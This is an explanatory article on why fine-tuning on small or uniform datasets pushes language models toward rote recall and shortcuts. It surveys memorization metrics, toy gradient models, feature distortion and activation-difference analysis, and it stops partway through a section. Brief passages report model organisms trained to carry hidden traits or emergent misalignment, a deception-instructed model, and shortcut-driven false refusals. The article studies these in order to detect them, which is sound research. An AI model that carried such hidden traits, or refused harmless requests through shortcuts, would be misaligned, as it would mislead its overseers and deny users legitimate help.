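# How fine-tuning on narrow datasets pushes language models toward rote recall

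## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to recall instead of generalize?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to adapt a model to a field such as medicine or law, and to teach it to decline dangerous requests. Whether the dataset holds a few hundred examples or a million similar ones, a model can do well on them without having learned the rule behind them. It may have memorized each example, or it may rely on a cue they all share.

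### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the process on pairs of a prompt and a target answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that both stages use the same loss, which is the quantity that training drives down. It is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens:

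$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{n,t}\mid x_n,\, y_{n,<t})$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th prompt, $y_{n,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its target answer, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $M$ is the number of target tokens. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one at 0.99 adds about 0.01. The sum usually excludes the prompt tokens. For one variant of its model, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes computing the loss on every assistant turn of a conversation and masking everything else.

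*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this loss as comparing the model's predictions with a target that puts probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on all others. The loss therefore depends on exact wording, and a model's tendency to decline a request politely does not lower it if the model would use different words from the target's.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the main alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues write the new version of an $m$ by $n$ weight matrix $W_0$ as $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ is $m$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $n$, the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ sets the scale. LoRA trains $r(m+n)$ numbers per matrix instead of the $mn$ that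 full fine-tuning trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

This is still plenty of room for a small dataset. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. But models with equal scores can still differ. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways, and that LoRA usually, but not always, causes less catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data.

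### One dataset, several things to learn

Suppose a developer collects 200 harmful requests and pairs every one with the same reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The developer wants the model to decline harmful requests and keep answering harmless ones. But a model could learn any of several quite different behaviors and still fit these 200 examples.

One model apologizes when it receives one of the 200 requests, or something very close to one, and otherwise behaves as it did before. This is item recall, which means reproducing particular training examples or answering only when cued as in training. Another model has learned a dataset-wide shortcut, a cue or tendency common to all the examples that lowers the training loss without the intended rule. The crudest shortcut is to apologize to everyone. If all 200 requests contain an alarming word such as "poison" or "kill", a subtler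 shortcut is to apologize whenever such a word appears. Rote recall includes both item recall and dataset-wide shortcuts. The model the developer hoped for generalizes, meaning that it behaves correctly on inputs that differ from the training examples in a stated way, such as wording, task or domain.

If the original model would have answered all of the requests below, the learners respond like this:

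| Request | Item recall | Shortcut: always apologize | Shortcut: alarming words | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 200, word for word | Apologizes | Apologizes | Apologizes | Apologizes |
| "What should I tell my grandmother's bank so that it moves her savings to me?" | Answers | Apologizes | Answers | Apologizes |
| "How do I kill a stuck process on my computer?" | Answers | Apologizes | Apologizes | Answers |
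| "How do I bake rye bread?" | Answers | Apologizes | Answers | Answers |

All four models can reach a training loss close to zero, so the developer can't tell from the loss which one they have. Testing only on new harmful requests isn't enough either, because the model that always apologizes would get a perfect score. The test also needs harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, to detect false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request because of that resemblance.

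### Measuring verbatim memorization

Much of the research on recall measures word-for-word reproduction of training text, which is a stricter standard than item recall. In the usual test, called extraction from a prefix, a researcher gives the model the opening tokens of a training sequence and lets it continue, taking the most probable token at each step. If the continuation matches the original exactly, the sequence counts as memorized. Slack and Al Moubayed, in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, used prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and asked for the next 20. They also computed a looser score called n-gram overlap, which is the share of runs of four, five or six consecutive tokens that the output has in common with the original, whatever order the runs appear in.

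One study fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim memorization rose steeply in the first few passes, often well before performance on held-out data peaked, and most sequences that became extractable had elevated n-gram scores beforehand. These findings concern small datasets that a model sees repeatedly. Because every dataset was capped at 5,000 examples, the results don't show how much of the effect came from small size and how much from repetition.

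In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained on a million sequences in a single pass. They then tested whether the model could complete a 50-token prefix with the 50 tokens that followed it in the data, excluding every sequence that the original model could already complete. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the memorized share ranged from 0.015% on general web text to about 4.6% on the Enron collection of company emails. Their further analysis suggests that duplicated and templated text drives much of the memorization in email and chat data, even though the datasets are large.

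Extraction is an imperfect test of memorization because a model can easily produce some strings it has never seen. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. Counterfactual memorization is a better test. As described in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), it compares a model trained with a given sequence to one trained without it. If both do well on the sequence, the first model did not need to store it.

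Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter version. They take the lowest loss that a string ever reaches while it is left out of training, $L^*_{\text{out}}$, and compare it with the loss $L_{\text{in}}$ when the string is included:

$$\text{memorization} = \frac{L^*_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}}}{L^*_{\text{out}}}$$

The score is zero until $L_{\text{in}}$ drops below $L^*_{\text{out}}$. For example, if a German speaker and an English speaker both memorize a German paragraph, they recite the same words, but the English speaker relies on rote for more of them. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In an experiment that trained the open model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorized first under a fixed loss threshold, but the rarest did under the stricter measure.

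They also found that by the time a model did best on unseen strings, it had memorized a good part of its training strings, and in some grammars nearly all of them. So recall and generalization can increase together. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports a compatible result from increasing the pressure to memorize in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model. Accuracy on benchmark questions seen in training rose substantially, while accuracy on unseen ones stayed flat. A high memorization score is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn the rule, unless the model also fails on changed inputs.

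In the example of the 200 apologies, all four learners in the table reproduce the target reply exactly when prompted with a training request, so an extraction test flags all four. Leaving one request out of training and then testing it is more informative, because the learner that only stored items would answer that request, while learners using either of the two shortcuts or the intended rule would still produce the apology.

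### Small datasets and narrow ones

A dataset is small when it has few examples, and narrow when its examples share a topic, format or answer, however many there are. The two are easy to confuse because, as Thinking Machines observes, training after pretraining generally involves both smaller datasets and narrower domains. Each kind of similarity between examples leaves a different question unanswered.

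Similar training inputs don't show where a rule stops applying. If all 200 requests concern weapons, the data doesn't show how to handle requests about fraud, and if none is harmless, it doesn't show which requests the model should still answer. If every answer is the same apology, the model can predict it perfectly while ignoring the request. If every example is one short English question, the model may tie the new behavior to that format, and the same request might get through in German or in the middle of a long conversation.

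A dataset's size, the variety of its inputs and the variety of its outputs can change independently. For example, a dataset of twenty thousand requests covering every kind of harm, all answered with the same apology, is large and has varied inputs but uniform outputs. A dataset with only two hundred requests is hardly narrow if they cover many subjects and formats and have individually written replies. An experimenter who shrinks a dataset by dropping whole topics changes both its size and its variety, so they can't tell which caused the result.

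### Looking inside the model

Behavior alone can leave several explanations standing, so researchers also examine what fine-tuning changes within the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. In simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

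$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, on the same input and at the same layer, gives the activation difference.

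A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To check that the probe has not merely fitted noise, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the activations down into component features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.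 A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which one overwrites an activation during one run of the model with a stored activation from another run and observes how the output changes. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching in an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" pushes the answer toward "Paris", that activation carried information that determines the answer. To study fine-tuning, one can also patch activations between the original and fine-tuned models on the same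 prompt. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that, in idealized cases, patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on several sites together.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of activations. One collects the activations of two models on the same tokens into matrices $X$ and $Y$, subtracts the average from each column, and computes

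$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the tokens in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tracks the score between a model and its pretrained original during fine-tuning and reads a fall as representation drift, a change in how the model encodes the same input. But CKA is a summary, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) cautions that it does not identify which features two models share. It also has a blind spot that matters for shortcuts. If fine-tuning added one constant vector to every activation, subtracting the column averages would remove it and CKA would stay at exactly 1.

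A large change in a layer during fine-tuning doesn't show that the layer is important for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on six datasets for sentiment, translation and question answering. The layers that changed most were mostly not the ones containing the components most responsible for task performance.

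### The claim and what would test it

The claim examined here is that when fine-tuning examples are few or very similar, the model learns rote recall instead of the general rule its developers wanted. This combines two claims, one about the number of examples and one about their similarity, and either could be true without the other.

The most direct evidence of recall would be a model that handles its training examples and close copies of them but fails when the wording, format or domain changes. If the failure comes from a lack of variety in the data, a model trained on the same number of more varied examples should do better. If it comes from the size of the dataset, a model trained on more examples of the same variety should do better. A difference in activations between the base and fine-tuned models that looks alike on every input would also suggest a dataset-wide shortcut, if removing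 that difference also removes the new behavior.

A model that trained on a small or uniform set and still gets new cases right in both directions would be evidence against the claim. It would decline the request about the grandmother's savings and answer the one about the stuck process. Results are harder to interpret when a narrow dataset changes behavior on subjects it never mentions. Such a change is too broad to be recall of individual items, but it could come from a crude tendency or from something closer to a rule. Every such test needs to include the original model's answers to the same questions, since a request that it already declined before fine-tuning reveals little about what the new examples taught.

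## Why would a small, uniform dataset favor recall over a rule?

If a rule and a shortcut give the same answers on every training example, they have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the rule. Which one the model learns depends on its starting weights and on gradient descent, the procedure that changes those weights during training.

At each step, gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the output for an example is too low, every cue in that example gains weight, including cues unrelated to why the answer is right.

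Training steps also shrink as the model starts to fit the answers. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token. The size of this derivative falls from 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A model that has fitted its answers through a shortcut therefore gets very little further push toward the rule, and the same shrinking derivative can leave a newly memorized fact hard to use.

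### A rule, a shared cue and one example

A model with two weights shows all of this. Its output is $w_r x_r + w_s x_s$, where $x_r$ measures the feature the rule depends on and $x_s$ measures a cue that happens to accompany it. The only training input is (1, 2), with target 1. Both weights start at zero, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1, so each update adds 0.1 times the remaining error times (1, 2) to the weights.

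| Updates | $w_r$ | $w_s$ | Output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The trained model fits its training example exactly, but it outputs only 0.2 on the input (1, 0), which has the rule feature without the cue, and 0.8 on (0, 2), which has the cue without the rule feature. Any pair of weights with $w_r + 2w_s = 1$ fits the example equally well, including (1, 0), which uses only the rule, and (0, 0.5), which uses only the shortcut. Gradient descent reached a solution that relies mostly on the shortcut because the cue is twice as large as the rule feature. The cue's weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the output, so the cue supplies four fifths of the total.

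If we add a contrasting example, the input (0, 2) with target 0, fitting it requires $2w_s = 0$. The original example then requires $w_r = 1$, so only the pure rule fits both examples, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

The contrasting example helps because it differs from the first. Adding more copies of (1, 2), even a million, would leave the weights at (0.2, 0.4). The input (1, 3) with target 1 would work as well as the contrasting example, because the cue would change while the answer stayed the same. This is the simplest form of the argument for diverse prompts.

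Fine-tuning, however, starts from pretrained weights. If those are (0.9, 0), the same single example moves them only to (0.92, 0.04), and the rule feature alone yields 0.92. If they are (0, 0.4), the example moves them to (0.04, 0.48), and the model barely uses the rule feature. In this simple setting, a uniform dataset leaves an existing rule nearly intact but can't teach the model a new one.

### Shortcut or item recall?

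A small extension shows when the model would store individual items instead. Return to the 200 harmful requests that all have the same apology as their answer. Give each request one feature that it shares with all the others and one that belongs to it alone, both of size 1, and let the target 1 stand for apologizing. Every example pushes up the shared weight, but only one example pushes up each individual weight. With $n$ examples, the shared weight grows $n$ times as fast, and training from zero ends at

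$$w_{\text{shared}} = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad w_{\text{individual}} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With one example, each of the two features contributes half of the answer. With 200 examples, the shared feature contributes 99.5%, so the model responds with an apology to any new request that has this feature, whether or not the request is harmful.

Suppose instead that half of the targets are 1 and half are −1, with no pattern. The training updates to the shared weight cancel, so it ends at zero, and each individual weight has to reach 1 or −1 on its own. This model has stored 200 items and outputs zero for a new request.

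So uniform answers favor the dataset-wide shortcut, and more examples of the same kind strengthen it. Recall of individual items dominates when the answers vary in ways that no available cue explains, and it plays a larger part when there are few examples. This calculation holds the features fixed, but fine-tuning also changes them.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed a very simple network in which the features do change. Its output is $v^\top B x$. The first layer $B$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ entries into $k$ features, and the output layer $v$, which they call the head, combines these into one number. With squared loss summed over the training examples, the gradients are

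$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i e_i\, v\, x_i^\top, \qquad \nabla_v L = 2\sum_i e_i\, B x_i, \qquad e_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$$

Each row of the first-layer gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in their span. Take an input $u$ that is orthogonal to all of them, meaning that $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every $i$. Then

$$(\nabla_B L)\,u = 2\sum_i e_i\, v\,(x_i^\top u) = 0$$

and no update changes $Bu$, the features of $u$. The head does change during training. The network ends up applying a new head to old features when it receives $u$.

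A case with two inputs and one feature shows the damage. Let the right answer be $x_1 + x_2$, and suppose pretraining has produced $B = (1, 1)$, so the network is correct on every input if its head is 1. The head starts at zero, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. Training the head alone brings it to 1, and the network then correctly outputs 1 on the unseen input (0, 1). If both layers are trained, the head $v$ and the first entry $b_1$ rise together. In the limit of very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Fitting the training example requires $v b_1 = 1$, so $b_1$ ends near 1.27 and $v$ near 0.79. The second entry of $B$ stays at 1, so the network outputs about 0.79 on (0, 1) instead of 1.

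Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. It gives a lower bound on the expected squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

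Here $w_\star$ is the true linear rule and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the new inputs, and its smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive if those inputs span the whole space. The angle $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the directions the pretrained features use and those missing from the training data. Finally, $\varphi$ measures the mismatch between the initial head $v_0$ and the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$.

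The proof depends on the two layers changing together. The features are frozen in the missing directions, so the head has to come close to the ideal one to answer correctly there. But moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs, and the network then gets those inputs wrong. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

The result depends more on the variety of inputs than on their number. Size matters because a few examples can't span many directions. But a thousand copies of one input span only one direction, and even a very large dataset can leave directions out. The bound also requires a poor initial head, since it gives no information when $\varphi = 0$. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so the theorem applies more directly to classifiers that receive a new, random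 head.

The experiments in the 2022 paper used such classifiers on images. They compared full fine-tuning with training only the head, using six training datasets and ten test sets that differed from them. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images from the training distribution, averaging 85.1% against 82.9%, but less accurate on the shifted test sets, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%. One of the largest gaps came from models trained to classify sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% and head-only training 79.7%. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference.

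The remedy that follows from the theorem, training the head first and then the whole network, also worked, with 85.7% accuracy on the training distribution and 68.9% on the shifted test sets. Direct measurements of the features gave weaker support. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution only about 13% further than those of shifted images, whereas in the linear theory the features of orthogonal inputs don't move at all. Fine-tuning's disadvantage also reversed when the pretrained features were worse or when the test images closely resembled the training images. The results of Li, Sen and colleagues on language models also suggest that a large change in the features need not be what determines behavior.

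### How verbatim memorization builds up

In the linear examples, repeating an input did not change the solution that training reached. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of passes, so repetition determines how closely the model fits each example. Slack and Al Moubayed trained models repeatedly on small datasets and found that larger models memorized more. The table shows the share of training samples whose 20-token continuation the model reproduced exactly, averaged over question-answering, summarization and instruction datasets. It also shows the effect of two countermeasures.

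| Model | No countermeasure | Early stopping on n-gram overlap | n-gram penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

Early stopping ended training once the average n-gram overlap with the training data passed 20%. The penalty discouraged the fine-tuned model from becoming much more confident than the original model about particular short runs of tokens. Task performance stayed within 7 to 8% of its best value with early stopping, and within about 5% with the penalty, so it did not depend on most of the word-for-word copying.

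The usual ways of choosing when to stop training did not prevent memorization. Choosing the checkpoint that best predicted held-out text led to especially high memorization in instruction tuning. Choosing the checkpoint with the best task performance reduced memorization but worsened predictions of held-out text.

Slack and Al Moubayed also sorted phrases by subject and found the most memorization in medical text, questions and named entities, and the least in financial text, news and reviews. They suggest that templates explain the difference, because a template gives the model the same run of tokens many times. If so, repetition within the dataset increases memorization, in addition to the rise that comes from training on the whole dataset repeatedly.

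### Predicting which sequences a model will memorize

Borkar and colleagues tried to predict, before fine-tuning, which sequences a model would memorize. They computed several measures using only each sequence and the original model, including how well the text compresses, how low a probability the model assigns it, and how far the loss on it falls after one trial gradient step, which they then undid. They used one fine-tuning run to train a classifier to predict memorization from these measures.

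The standard score for such a classifier is the probability that it ranks a random memorized sequence above a random non-memorized one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Pythia-1.4B, the score ranged from 0.900 on chat logs to 0.999 on books, even after the researchers removed near-duplicate sequences. In a fresh sample of general web text, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk contained 94.6% of those the model later memorized. In chat logs, the top 1% contained only 7.2%, partly because memorization is more common there and the top 1% is too small to include most of the memorized sequences.

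The researchers also removed the riskiest 10% of sequences and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. Memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on computer code and from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematical text, while removing a random 10% barely changed it. Some drop is almost guaranteed if the classifier is good, since the sequences most likely to count as memorized are gone. But the results on mathematical text also show that the model did not memorize other sequences instead.

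Ease of learning did not fully explain which sequences the model memorized. Those it memorized also tended to contain text that recurred more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues matched each memorized sequence with non-memorized ones that had nearly the same starting loss and the same drop after one step, then counted how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's second half occurred elsewhere in the data. Among mathematical sequences that Pythia-1.4B learned unusually fast, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. Among chat sequences that it learned unusually slowly, the medians were about 5,600 and 84. The pattern reversed for this model on the Enron emails, perhaps because nearly all of them share headers and disclaimers, but it returned when the researchers counted 32-token runs instead.

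A million sequences is not a small dataset, so this is evidence about uniformity. The study compared matched sequences rather than adding repetitions experimentally, so some other property of repeated text could contribute. Larger models again memorized more. In the Qwen-2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by about 2.5 on chat and 6.8 on web text. The 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93 to 95% of the sequences that the smallest model did, plus many others.

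### Does recall replace the rule?

A model that memorizes may still retain the rule. Wrong labels make a good test because no correct rule produces them, so a model can fit them only by storing exceptions.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on datasets after replacing some of the labels at random. They usually trained until the network had fitted nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones. When they replaced 80% of the labels, about 72% were wrong, because a random replacement sometimes matches the original. A simple network trained on handwritten digits with these labels classified only 34% of new digits correctly.

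They then built a probe from the network's activations. For each class, they collected a layer's activations on all the training images with that label, whether or not the label was correct, and found the subspace that captured 99% of their variance. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with its activation. On the later layers of the digit network, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, even though it was built using only the same corrupted labels. On pictures of clothing, a probe on one layer of another network was right about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the network itself.

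A probe can exploit structure in the images that training did not create, so these numbers need a control. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) compared trained networks with untrained ones with random weights. For the digit network at the 80% setting, the probe did better on the untrained network than on the trained one. The gap between 80% and 34% is therefore poor evidence that the network learned a rule in training and later failed to use it. The evidence is firmer for a second probe, which represents each class by a single direction and, at its best layer, did better on trained than on untrained networks in all but one case.

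In the same study, accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose early in training for both the networks and the probes. As the networks went on to fit the wrong labels, their test accuracy fell considerably, while the best probes' accuracy usually fell less and then leveled off.

The researchers also replaced the output layer's weights with the second probe's class directions, without further training. When made late in training, this edit immediately raised test accuracy in most cases. Accuracy on the corrupted training labels dropped to roughly the share of labels that were true, so the edited networks had largely stopped reproducing the memorized errors. The edit failed on ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, especially when few labels were wrong, and they did not test transformers. When they edited networks partway through training and then resumed training on the same data,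 test accuracy often fell again.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch. In one task, the model added pairs of four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a false answer that differed from the true one in every digit. The model first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the true answer to almost all of the falsely labeled sums, though its training data contained only false answers for them. It started to produce the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

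The correct sums remained inside the model. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers, to read the first digit of the answer. At the third of four layers, they got the true digit for about half of the memorized false sums and the false digit for about a tenth. At the final layer, they got the false digit almost every time. For the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, whose true answer is 7564, they found a neuron whose activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its behavior on other sums hardly changed. When they replaced the activations inside MLP layers with those from a checkpoint saved before memorization, recall of false answers fell sharply, but performance on new sums changed only slightly.

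In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", including some for which it had memorized false answers. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations at certain layers, the memorized false answers became much less likely, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions. If the model had simply stored each false answer, it would not have needed to work out who Adam's mentor is. Its recall of the false answers therefore depended partly on the intermediate results that the rule produced.

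Du and colleagues obtained similar results with 2% and 10% false answers, but they expect generalization to collapse eventually as the share rises. Their training data also favored the rule more than a uniform fine-tuning set would, because it included 38,000 correct sums over a wide range of numbers, and no simple shortcut would have fitted them all. Two hundred identical apologies fit the rule "decline harmful requests" and the shortcut "always apologize" equally well, so if a model trained on them follows the rule, much of the reason must be its pretraining.

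## What trace does narrow training leave in a model's activations?

If every document in a fine-tuning set is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss on all of them by making words about baking more likely in any context. Such a dataset-wide shortcut should shift the model's activations even on text unrelated to cakes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found shifts of this kind in four kinds of narrowly trained model. Most of these models had trained on about 40,000 documents each, so the evidence is more about the effect of training on similar documents than of training on few documents.

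### Turning an activation difference into words

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of general text. They compared the residual stream at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over the passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

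Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token position $j$ of passage $x_i$. Changes that differ from passage to passage tend to average out, leaving the change that fine-tuning adds to the activations on every passage.

The average is a vector of a thousand or more numbers, so the researchers used two methods to translate it into words. With the logit lens, they listed the tokens that the output layer scores highest for this vector. With Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt that repeats a few tokens, in a form like "dog → dog, seven → seven, ?", and replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the vector. If the model continues the pattern, it tends to produce a word that fits the vector.

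The top Patchscope tokens included "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "culinary" for one trained on false tips about cakes. GPT-5 mini compared the top 20 tokens with a description of the training data. At the most informative position, it rated between 20% and 80% of them as relevant, depending on the model and the type of training. Patchscope produced far fewer relevant tokens from the average activations of either the original or the fine-tuned model alone.

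The vector also changes what the model writes. The researchers added a scaled copy of it at every token position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary chat prompts, an intervention called steering. They used the largest scale at which the answers stayed coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks. Overall, the steered answers were much closer in meaning to the training data than the unsteered ones.

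### A test on 33 models

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual property so that they can study it. Minder and colleagues tested 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that assert one of five sets of false facts, for example that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban.
- Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also causes emergent misalignment, meaning bad behavior on other subjects.
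- Six had learned a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word.
- One had trained only on lists of numbers, chosen so that it would acquire a preference for cats.

An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had trained on, without seeing the training data. It received the token lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and had to rely on chatting with the models. A language model with access to the correct answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had the broad objective right.

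| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A general answer is enough for a score of 2, such as "business strategy" for documents that describe why a car company's productivity rose. So the trace reliably reveals the subject of the documents, but much less often their particular claims. Still, most of the success clearly came from the readings. A weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, reached 97% with them in a single run, against 12% for its chat-only version with 50 prompts. The chat-only agents did better on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly show that they are playing a game.

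Relying heavily on language models as judges may introduce errors. When the researchers compared three graders of token relevance, the graders' ratings agreed only moderately, and GPT-5 mini rated the most tokens relevant. But all three rated many more tokens relevant for the activation difference than for either model's activations alone.

The trace doesn't depend on LoRA, since full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger one. It also appears beyond the start of a text, although later positions generally carry less information. For the false facts in two of the models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the raw pretrained model instead of those of the chat model that the narrow training had started from. The difference then also included the much larger effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

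### Does the model use the shift?

A readable vector could be a by-product that has no effect on the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues therefore removed it and measured the loss. They ran the original and fine-tuned models in parallel on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation $h^{\text{ft}}$ with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

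The matrix $P$ keeps only the component of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. If $\bar\delta$ pointed along the first of two axes, an original activation of (0.2, 1.0) and a fine-tuned one of (3.0, 1.5) would combine into (0.2, 1.5). The edit is a form of activation patching that undoes the change in one direction and leaves the rest of the fine-tuning in place. The researchers applied it at every token position in the middle layer and computed the effect as

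$$\Delta = \text{loss with the edit} - \text{loss without it}$$

If the shift is a shortcut tied to the training data, $\Delta$ should be positive on that data, because the model does worse there without the shift. It should be negative on general text, because a push toward cakes or Kansas makes the model's predictions worse.

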